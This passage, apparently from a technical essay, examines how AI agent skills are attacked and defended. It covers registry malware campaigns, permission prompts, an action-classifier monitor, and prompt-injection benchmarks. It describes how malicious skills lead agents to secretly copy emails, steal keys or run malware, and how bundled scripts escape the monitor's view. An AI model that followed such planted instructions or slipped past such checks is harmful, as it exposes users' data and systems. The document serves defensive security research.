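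Part of the guarantee can be recovered later, when the agent uses its tools. Java needed its verifier mainly to ensure that an applet could not get around the permission checks. Instructions in prose can take effect only through the agent's tools, and the software that runs those tools can inspect each request. A strict enough checker can establish before `total.py` runs that it cannot reach the network. For the instruction to email the total, the dependable check is to inspect the recipient's address when the agent tries to send the message.

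## Marketplace review and what has been found in skill registries

Checking an address as the agent sends a message protects one user at a time, but a registry can act earlier by refusing to distribute a harmful skill to anyone. Phone app and browser extension stores have reviewed strangers' software like this for more than fifteen years. They rely partly on scanners, but they can also question a publisher, check the publisher's other uploads, and withdraw a program that people are already using.

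### How a store reviews software

A full review of `expense-report` would have six steps.

1. The accounts department opens a publisher's account and uploads the folder with a description.
2. The registry scans the files, compares them with known malware and checks the account's history.
3. A reviewer reads anything the scan marked as doubtful, and may try out the skill or ask why it needs to send email.
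4. The registry publishes the skill, and its download count starts to rise.
5. The department uploads a new version with a different recipient's address, and the registry repeats the checks.
6. If someone reports that the new address belongs to a thief, the registry removes the listing and, if it can, disables the copies people have installed.

Human inspection is the most labor-intensive step. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues report that their annotators spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk report that people were publishing several hundred new skills a day by early February 2026. At 500 skills a day, inspection would take 125 to 250 hours, or a full day's work for 16 to 31 reviewers, not counting updates. A large company could pay for that, but a young open-source project probably could not.

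### What review achieved for apps and extensions

Early Android had both an official store and several less supervised ones. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2012) examined 204,040 apps collected from five stores in mid-2011. It found 32 malicious apps (0.02%) in Google's official store and 179 in the other four, where the rates ran from 0.20% to 0.47%. Google was already scanning apps automatically by then. In February 2012 it said that potentially malicious downloads had fallen by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, though it could count only the ones it knew about.

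*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015), by Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google, reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all those submitted to the Chrome store. Google removed half of the malicious ones within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but these infected more than 50 million users.

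Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) studied the same store from outside Google in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* and found that extensions containing malware stayed there for an average of 380 days. This is compatible with Google's figure of 25 minutes, because outsiders mostly see the extensions that got past the first checks, and a few that last for years raise the average. Chrome's review seems to have stopped most malicious submissions quickly, but the rest stayed available to users for a long time, so a store can do a lot of harm even when a very small share of its listings is malicious.

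### Why Chrome banned remotely hosted code

A store's reviewers can only judge what a publisher submits. Chrome extensions used to be able to download program code from the publisher's server each time they ran, so the publisher could change what an extension did after approval without submitting an update. For example, an extension that only changed the colours of web pages when reviewers approved it could start recording passwords the next day.

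Manifest V3, a version of Chrome's extension format introduced in January 2021, ended this practice. Google now requires an extension's package to contain all of its logic, and explains in its developer documentation that this lets reviewers assess extensions more reliably. Apple similarly bars iPhone apps from downloading code that changes their features.

An approved extension can still become malicious despite the ban on remotely loaded code. In December 2024 attackers took over the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, a security company, and published a malicious version of its extension, which stayed available for about a day. But updates have to pass through the store, which can inspect them and keep copies for investigators. It can do neither with code that an extension loads from its publisher's own server.

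Skill registries could adopt the same rule for code, and the ban would inconvenience few honest publishers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub depended on outside files that could change how the skills behaved, compared with 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

However, Chrome's rule still lets extensions download data, such as settings or prices, and an agent has no firm boundary between data and instructions. Snyk's figures give a rough idea of how many skills would be affected if the ban also covered data. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills fetched third-party content, as did 9 of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Many of these skills are useful because they read web pages or messages, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

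Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill that offered advice on banks and brokerages. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products with referral links that earned its publisher money. The skill would probably have satisfied Chrome's rule because the list was data, but the list determined what the agent recommended, and the publisher could change it at any time. The content an agent loads can therefore differ from the content a registry approved. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same problem in a June 2026 test by the security company AIR.

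### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from less than 1% to more than a quarter, largely because studies count different things. A *vulnerable* skill contains something that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A *malicious* skill is one whose author means to cause harm. The careless version of `expense-report` that searches the employee's whole home directory is vulnerable but not malicious.

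The best-known figure for vulnerable skills comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it examined. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index public code repositories. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and skills whose repositories had disappeared, then checked the rest with a system that combined fixed rules with language models. Allowing for errors and for variation between runs, they estimate that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

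The study counted as vulnerabilities deliberate malware, insecure code and patterns that were merely risky, such as failing to specify the version of a software library. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4% in a smaller sample, because their purpose is to attack systems. Without that category, the overall figure falls from 26.1% to 24.8%. The 26.1% is therefore the share of skills that deserve a closer look, not the share that attack their users.

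Liu and colleagues also found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills, which they thought strongly suggested malicious intent. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that interpretation. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and tested what the suspicious ones did.

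1. Rules and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container, with fake passwords and keys for it to steal, for up to 60 seconds at a time. Of the 4,287, 762 did something that called for further investigation.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 independently and agreed that 157 were malicious.

That is 0.16% of the collection. Many of the other suspicious skills had innocent explanations. For example, the earlier study rated reading a stored key as high severity, but it can be a normal part of logging in.

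The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed skills would include about 80 malicious ones, raising the overall rate to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, code that waits for some condition and had not run during the test. If the same share of all unconfirmed skills had dormant triggers and all of those skills were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. The study does not establish how many were, so its confirmed count is much more certain than any estimate of the true rate.

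Reviewers who read only scripts would have missed most of the harmful content. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills, of which 84.2% were in `SKILL.md` and 8.5% in scripts. One email skill instructed the agent to copy every message to the attacker without telling the user. The most common type was a command to download and run a program, which is code even when it appears in a document, so the 84.2% did not consist entirely of persuasive prose.

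### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

The largest known attack on a skill registry targeted users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can use its files, programs and network connection. Most users get skills from OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, dated the first wave of malicious uploads to 27 January 2026. The group saw no evidence that ClawHub scanned submissions and found many of the harmful instructions in plain text in the first paragraph of `SKILL.md`.

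A few days later the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It counted 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers, automatic updaters and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. Their instructions listed a supposed prerequisite for the user to install, which was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

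On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on 3,016 OpenClaw skills. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, and VirusTotal distinguished careless skills from those clearly meant to do harm. It attributed 314 malicious skills to one publisher. Koi and VirusTotal published identical hashes for the Windows and Mac malware, so these 314 skills and Koi's 335 are probably mostly the same, and adding the two counts would exaggerate the size of the campaign.

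On 16 February, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub. The count had more than doubled in two weeks, but the share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because ClawHub was growing even faster.

Another widely repeated figure does not fit these totals. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Eight hundred is 20% of 4,000, which was about the size of ClawHub in early February. The 20% may come from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills. Unit 42 also cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17%, but that is a share of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first few weeks.

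Later counts are lower than Koi's 824. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. Pogorelec (2026) reported a November count by the security company Acronis in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. These figures come from different collections, so the decrease is not evidence that ClawHub became safer.

### Why the malicious rates differ

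*MalSkills* (2026) applied an automated detector to about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and two researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, classified 49 as likely malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
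| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | 49 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 from ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |

Bulk uploading accounts for much of the difference. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is in line with the two largest studies. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, 85 came from a single publisher who imitated one brand after another. Without those 85, their rate drops to 0.07%. A registry's rate of malicious skills in a given week may therefore depend mainly on whether one person is uploading copies in bulk.

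Reported rates also depend on how much proof researchers require before they call a skill malicious. Snyk and Koi studied ClawHub within days of each other, and Koi's rate, 11.9%, was six times Snyk's. Snyk's scanner flagged suspicious downloads in a similar share of skills, 10.9%, but Snyk called a skill malicious only after someone had confirmed it by hand. Snyk's 13.4% figure, which news reports often quote, is the share of skills with at least one critical warning. Most of these counts also come from companies that sell protection against malicious skills and so have some incentive to report high numbers.

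These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because people install some skills far more often than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but advised against treating popularity as proof of safety because publishers can inflate download numbers. Five months later, some malicious skills were trending on the same registry.

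### Popular skills that changed after publication

In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a campaign in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Someone had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copies appeared on skills.sh in early July and were harmless at first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | skills.sh records the first installs of the copied skills, which still match the originals |
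| 11 July | The attacker adds instructions that make agents run a program for stealing passwords and keys |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The skills were therefore malicious for 22 days. By the end, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. This total does not measure the number of victims, because the counters do not identify separate users, one person may have installed several of the skills, and some installs came before 11 July.

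The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, though PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July. That is much faster than the 22 days on skills.sh, although the comparison rests on one attacker and two packages. PyPI is much older, and several organisations routinely look for malware there. Detection on skill registries may get faster as more people watch them.

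According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that somebody had apparently reserved for later use. A review done only at submission would find nothing wrong with an empty listing or an exact copy of a good skill, so step 5 of the review, repeating the checks after every change, matters at least as much as the first inspection.

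### What the registries changed

ClawHub responded to the campaign within weeks. The OpenClaw project partnered with VirusTotal in February 2026, and iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reported that it also brought in the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, ClawHub can automatically approve skills that VirusTotal classifies as benign, shows a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills every day, which helps catch those that turn malicious after an update. ClawHub added its own scanner, ClawScan, and announced in June that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

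On skills.sh, users can see the results of outside companies' audits. For example, Snyk failed a skill named `clawhub` in March because its instructions contained a suspicious download link (skills.sh, 2026). Publishing an audit is a weaker measure than blocking a skill, since users have to read the result and act on it.

These changes have not kept out all malicious skills. Between February and May, while VirusTotal and ClawScan were running, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them installed password-stealing malware much as ClawHavoc had, and ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Because Unit 42 was looking for failures, we can't estimate from its five cases what proportion of malicious skills the new checks caught.

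*MalSkills* offers broader evidence of the same kind. Of its 400 confirmed malicious skills, 262 came from three registries that claimed to have security checks. The checks may still have made a difference, because the figure does not include skills those registries had already rejected.

In November AIR reported a campaign that had been publishing altered copies of popular programming skills since July. AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were copies that GitHub users had made of other repositories. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three separate audits.

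The closest thing to a measured improvement is an indirect comparison. Koi judged 11.9% of skills malicious in early February, while ClawHub had judged about 0.3% of those in Koc and colleagues' data malicious. Some decrease was certain, because the bulk campaign had ended and ClawHub had removed the campaign's skills. The two figures also rely on different judges, so they can't show how much of the decrease came from better screening.

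### What app-store history predicts for skills

Nearly 10% of the extensions submitted to Chrome were malicious, about the same share that Koi found on ClawHub in its first weeks. The main difference was that Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes, while ClawHub apparently had no screening. This suggests automated checks can remove most malicious submissions, especially those from bulk campaigns. The 85 imitation skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues traced to one publisher shared 26 identical lines, which a registry could detect with very little computation.

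The history also suggests that the remaining malicious skills will be few, popular and slow to disappear. Zenity's case fits this pattern well. A registry with limited staff would probably prevent more harm by having people inspect skills that are becoming popular, and every change to those skills, than by spreading the same effort over all new submissions.

Takedown will probably work less well for skills than for apps and extensions. Google can disable a malicious extension in users' browsers or remove a harmful app from their phones. When a registry removes a skill, existing copies stay in place, and Zenity warned that the malicious instructions might remain in other repositories and on users' machines. Deleting the skill's folder may not be enough either, since *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, once activated, caused the attacker's code to run in every later session, even if the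 user never used the skill again.

Attackers can also move to places with less supervision. In 2011, alternative Android stores had at least ten times the official store's rate of malicious apps, but most phone users stayed with the official store. Skill users have less reason to stay with one registry, because many agents can load a folder from any public repository. Stricter review on ClawHub or skills.sh could therefore reduce malicious installs from those registries by more than it reduces the total.

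To test these predictions, researchers would need figures like those Google published for Chrome in 2015, including how many malicious submissions the store detected and how quickly it removed them. As of early December 2026, no major skill registry appears to have published comparable figures.

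## Relying on the user's or the model's judgement

A malicious skill that gets past a registry can still fail if the user or the agent's model refuses to let it act.

### What permission dialogs asked

A permission dialog leaves a security decision to the user. The dialogs for signed ActiveX controls and applets showed little more than who had published the program.

Android phones gave users more information. In 2011, just before installing an app, the phone listed the permissions the app wanted, such as sending text messages or reading the address book, and it allowed the app only those permissions. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

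*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies of whether this worked. The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. Each person saw three permission warnings, drawn at random from eleven, and chose what each one allowed an app to do. The researchers then interviewed 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and watched them install an app on their own phones.

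In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three questions correctly. The questions were harder than they looked, because Android 2.2 had 134 permissions and some of them were misleading. Felt and colleagues changed the correct answer to their question about the camera permission after discovering that any app could view and edit the photo library without a permission.

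The lists helped some people. About a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well, and Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could warn others through user reviews. Reviews are a weaker safeguard for skills. Li and colleagues cite a security company that saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and praise them.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, began asking about sensitive permissions when an app first needed them. The timing helped people judge a request, because asking for the phone's location makes sense just after someone opens a map but looks odd in a calculator. People could also refuse one permission and keep the app. However, the phone did not ask again each time the app used a permission it had been granted, and it never asked about ordinary internet access. Someone who let an app read the address book to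 find friends got no further warning if the app then sent the contacts elsewhere.

### What the user of a skill approves

Installing a skill is more like installing an Android app in 2011 than in 2015, except that a skill comes with no enforced list of permissions. Li and colleagues call the mismatch between what a skill declares and what it can do a *consent gap*, and point out that it lasts through every later session. In December 2025 the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill described as a tool for converting images to GIFs. Once a user had approved it, the skill returned normal results to the agent while downloading and running ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment.

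Many agents ask more often than this. The three main arrangements leave different things unexamined.

| Arrangement | What the employee decides | What then happens without another question |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the skill once | Whether to install `expense-report` | Anything the agent can do |
| Approve each action | Whether to run this command or send this message | Whatever a script does after it starts |
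| Let a classifier approve | Whether to use the classifier, and any special rules for it | Every action the classifier considers safe |

An employee who chooses to approve each action may still see fewer prompts than expected. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that if the employee once answered "always allow" for a command, a skill can use that command without a new prompt. A skill's author can also remove prompts by listing tools in the skill's `allowed-tools` field. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Claude Code runs those tools without asking during the turn in which the skill is used.

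The prompt may also give the user too little information to make a decision. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), a script in a tampered skill copied the user's private keys to an outside server and then did the job the user expected. The agent's record showed a single command that had finished successfully. Only the operating system's records showed the script opening the keys and contacting the server. A prompt to approve "run `total.py`" gives an employee about as much information as the agent's record did.

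### How often people accept an agent's prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

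An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

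Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful on their own computers. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes cannot explain why the testers became less careful over time. Fatigue from answering prompts is a more likely reason.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of the rules allow any Python program, which would cover `total.py` and any malicious script that replaced it. Java administrators had responded to a demanding permission system in the same way, by granting every permission.

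### Letting a classifier approve

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have used *auto mode* by default, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. In auto mode, a *classifier*, here a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, answers most permission questions. Anthropic described the original design as follows:

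1. Actions that only read files, edits inside the project folder, and commands covered by a user's narrow rules go ahead without a check.
2. For any other action, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

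The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither the agent's arguments nor a prompt injection hidden in a receipt can directly influence its decision. If the employee asks for help with a claim and an instruction in the receipt makes the agent send the report to a stranger, the classifier only has to detect that the employee never mentioned the address. However, it might also block a report to the genuine accounts department if that address appears only in `SKILL.md` and nobody has configured the classifier to trust it.

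In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the later version blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than people did. Anthropic also reported that people stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Combining both judgements would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so asking a tired user as well adds almost nothing for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

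Skills expose a weakness that the experiment did not test. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the code because it appears in the agent's actions. A skill's bundled script was written earlier by someone else, so its code may not appear in anything the classifier sees. The classifier would then have to judge `total.py` largely by its name, as the employee did.

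### Three tests of whether the model refuses

A separate classifier is one way to use a model's judgement. Another is to let the agent's own model decline harmful instructions as it works through a skill, which the Java runtime could never do for an applet. Three groups of researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often models decline. In each benchmark, the user makes an innocent request and the danger comes from the skill or the files around it.

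| Benchmark | Tests | How the researchers decided that an attack had worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Skill-Inject*, February 2026 | 202 pairings of a harmful or doubtful instruction with a task | Language models judged whether the agent had carried out the instruction |
| *AgentTrap*, May 2026 | 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones | Signs of success fixed in advance, with a language model reviewing the less clear cases |
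| *SkillSafetyBench*, May 2026 | 155 cases built on 47 tasks | A separate program for each case looked for traces of the unsafe action |

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) divides its added instructions into two kinds. An agent should never follow obvious instructions, such as one to destroy the user's files. Contextual instructions, such as one to copy a document to an outside server, may be legitimate in one company and cause a leak in another.

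Agents often followed even the obvious instructions. In a single attempt, they carried out 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3% with GPT-5.2 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Model size was a poor guide to safety. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, followed the fewest instructions, while Sonnet 4.5, the middle one, followed 46.3%.

Schmotz and colleagues tested the contextual instructions under three conditions: the agent's standing instructions included a company policy that allowed the action, a policy that forbade it, or neither. Averaged over three models, agents followed the added instruction 46.8% of the time with no policy, 43.1% when the policy allowed it and 26.1% when the policy forbade it. The ban therefore helped but did not reliably stop the agents. Much of their caution was also misplaced, since they failed to do what the company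 wanted in more than half of the cases where the instruction was legitimate.

Moving the harmful part into a script made attacks more successful. For contextual instructions, the success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the model ran the script without reading it first.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) draws ten of its 91 malicious tasks from harmful skills on ClawHub and builds the other 81 by altering popular harmless ones. It records refusals separately from attacks that failed for other reasons. It also runs several models twice, once with a minimal set of tools and once inside a full commercial agent. The table shows some of the results for the malicious tasks.

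| Model and setting | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked or refused it | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

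In most of the other runs, the agent never reached the harmful step, left no evidence of an attack or gave an unclear result. These runs explain why Claude Haiku seemed fairly safe with minimal tools. It refused only one attack, and once Claude Code helped it get further through the tasks, 72 attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent rather than careful, and attacks may succeed more often against a more capable agent.

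Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code provides the best evidence in these tests that a model's judgement can contain a skill. It blocked 56 of the 91 attacks and refused none of the 50 harmless tasks. But 33 attacks succeeded, and most of the other models rarely refused.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hid misleading material in reference files, stored memories and helper programs as well as in the skills themselves. The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, 41.8% against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and 50.3% against Codex with the open model GLM-5.1. They succeeded in only 33.5% of cases against GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, so the software around a model matters as well as the model. The main results do not include a refusal rate. In August, *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, forthcoming in 2027) repeated the test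 with Codex and GPT-5.5 and measured a success rate of 38.7%, close to the original figure.

Both benchmarks suggest that models have the most trouble with attacks that resemble ordinary work. In Jin and colleagues' tests, attacks that used misleading examples and reference material succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, while those that tampered with the programs used to run code succeeded 19.2% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues found that agents often recognised hidden or openly manipulative instructions but tended to carry out harmful steps that looked like setting up software or connecting to a service.

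### Models that recognise an attack but carry it out

A comparison in *AgentTrap* suggests that the models could recognise many of the attacks they failed to block. Before running any agents, Zhuang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to review the skills' files, and it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills and 2 of the 50 harmless ones. When the same model used the skills as an agent in Codex CLI, 64 of the attacks succeeded and it blocked only two.

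The difference between the two jobs may account for this. The reviewer had no other task, was given a prompt about likely attacks, and could read every file. The agent was trying to finish the user's task and might never have opened the harmful file. A good prompt seems to matter a great deal, because a model given a plain request in Zhang and colleagues' study identified only 16 of 84 tampered skills.

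This is a reason to give the judgement to a separate model, as auto mode does, instead of relying on an agent to check its own work. A separate reviewer of the files would also see some of what an action classifier can't, since it could read `total.py` before the script ran. Like other scanners, it would still produce false alarms and inconsistent verdicts.

### Whether better models close the gap

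The exact rates in the three benchmarks are already dated. Schmotz and colleagues mostly tested models from 2025, and the other two groups used models available in the spring of 2026. AI companies have since released much stronger ones.

Tests on newer models show large improvements and large differences between models, though none involved malicious skills. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on models available in July 2026. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off and permission checks bypassed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks developed against the newer models might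 succeed more often.

More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting attacks. *ActBench* (2026) compared models inside the OpenClaw agent on harmless tasks and on matching attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 both scored 0.938 out of 1 on the harmless tasks, but 0.716 and 0.130 respectively for resisting attacks. In November, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reported tests of GPT-6 models controlling robots, a setting far removed from skills. None of the models refused an instruction, and GPT-6 Astra ended up in an unsafe state in 72% of attacks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. Extra reasoning apparently helped it complete harmful tasks too. Developers have to train models to resist attacks, and some have done much more of this than others.

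Even a model that resists almost every attack faces attackers who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

At the 15.9% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 58% of the time. When Schmotz and colleagues tried the obvious instructions at five different places in a skill, the actual figure for Opus was 19.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 96%, but the actual figure was 66.7%. The single attempts used a somewhat different set of instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model tends to resist or follow a given instruction fairly consistently. Simple repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the calculation implies.

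But instead of just repeating an attack, attackers can install the same agent themselves, revise a skill until it works, and only then publish it. Each installation from a registry is also another attempt. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.4%, and at that rate a skill with 10,000 users would harm about 40 of them. That may be an acceptable risk for an individual user, and it is far lower than the risk with most of the models tested in the spring. A company with thousands of employees, or a registry with millions of installs, should still expect some attacks to succeed.

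Harm that resembles routine work will be harder to eliminate, because the model may lack a necessary fact, however well it reasons. Unlike a scanner, a running agent has the employee's request, but it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the accounts department. Somebody at the company has to supply the list of approved addresses.

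## Isolation by the browser, the operating system and virtual machines

A list of approved addresses protects the company only if something enforces it when the user overlooks a warning or the model misclassifies an instruction. Isolation enforces the list by running code where it cannot reach what it might harm. Java's developers recommended isolation outside the runtime when they abandoned the Security Manager. By then, browsers had relied on such isolation for more than a decade to run JavaScript, the one kind of mobile code from the 1990s that almost everyone still uses.

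### Why JavaScript outlasted applets

JavaScript succeeded partly because it came with the browser, so nobody had to install a plugin, and because browser makers kept improving it while applets declined. It was also easier to make safe than applets were.

A script in a web page has a much narrower interface to the computer than an applet had. It can change the page, respond to clicks and request data from the web, but it has no function for opening arbitrary files. When a page needs a file, the browser shows a file picker and gives the page only what the user selects. In Pressler's classification this is a shallow sandbox. Java's designers started with a general-purpose library and added checks to the dangerous functions, whereas browser makers mostly left those functions out. They have since added a few, such as access to the camera, which a page can use only with the user's permission.

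The *same-origin policy* separates websites. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as `https`), a host name and a port number, and a script can normally read data only from its own page's origin. Suppose an employee is logged in to a bank in one tab and opens a stranger's page in another. A script on the stranger's page can make the browser send a request to the bank, but the browser blocks the script from reading the reply.

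This policy restricts reading far more than sending. A page can load images from almost any server, and each request can carry information. This does little harm when a stranger's page has no private data to send. But a skill such as `expense-report` handles private data, so sandboxes for agents have to control where data can go, which browsers largely did not do.

Browser makers also learned to deliver fixes quickly. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) points out that many people keep running an old version of a program after its maker has patched it, which leaves them open to attack by malicious sites. Chrome installs its own updates in the background, so a fix for JavaScript arrives with the browser. People who used applets also had to keep the Java plugin up to date.

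### Chromium's separate process for web content

In early 2008 the main browsers each ran as a single *process*, a running program whose memory the operating system stops other processes from reading. A flaw in the image-decoding code could give an attacker control of the whole browser and, usually, all of the user's permissions. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that perfect code is almost impossible in a project as large as a browser, so Google's developers added a sandbox to limit the damage from such flaws.

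*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Google Chrome, divides its work between a *rendering engine* and a *browser kernel*. The rendering engine does the complicated work on untrusted material, such as interpreting pages, decoding images and running JavaScript. The browser kernel stores cookies and passwords, connects to the network and interacts with the operating system. Each rendering engine runs in its own process, with so few permissions that the operating system refuses almost all its direct requests, so it has to go through the browser kernel.

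1. The browser kernel downloads a page and passes it to a rendering engine without interpreting it.
2. The rendering engine runs the page's scripts and draws the page in memory.
3. The browser kernel copies the finished picture to the screen.
4. When the user types, the browser kernel receives the keystrokes and forwards them only if the user is typing in the page.
5. If the page asks for a file, the browser kernel shows the file picker and records that this rendering engine may upload the chosen file.

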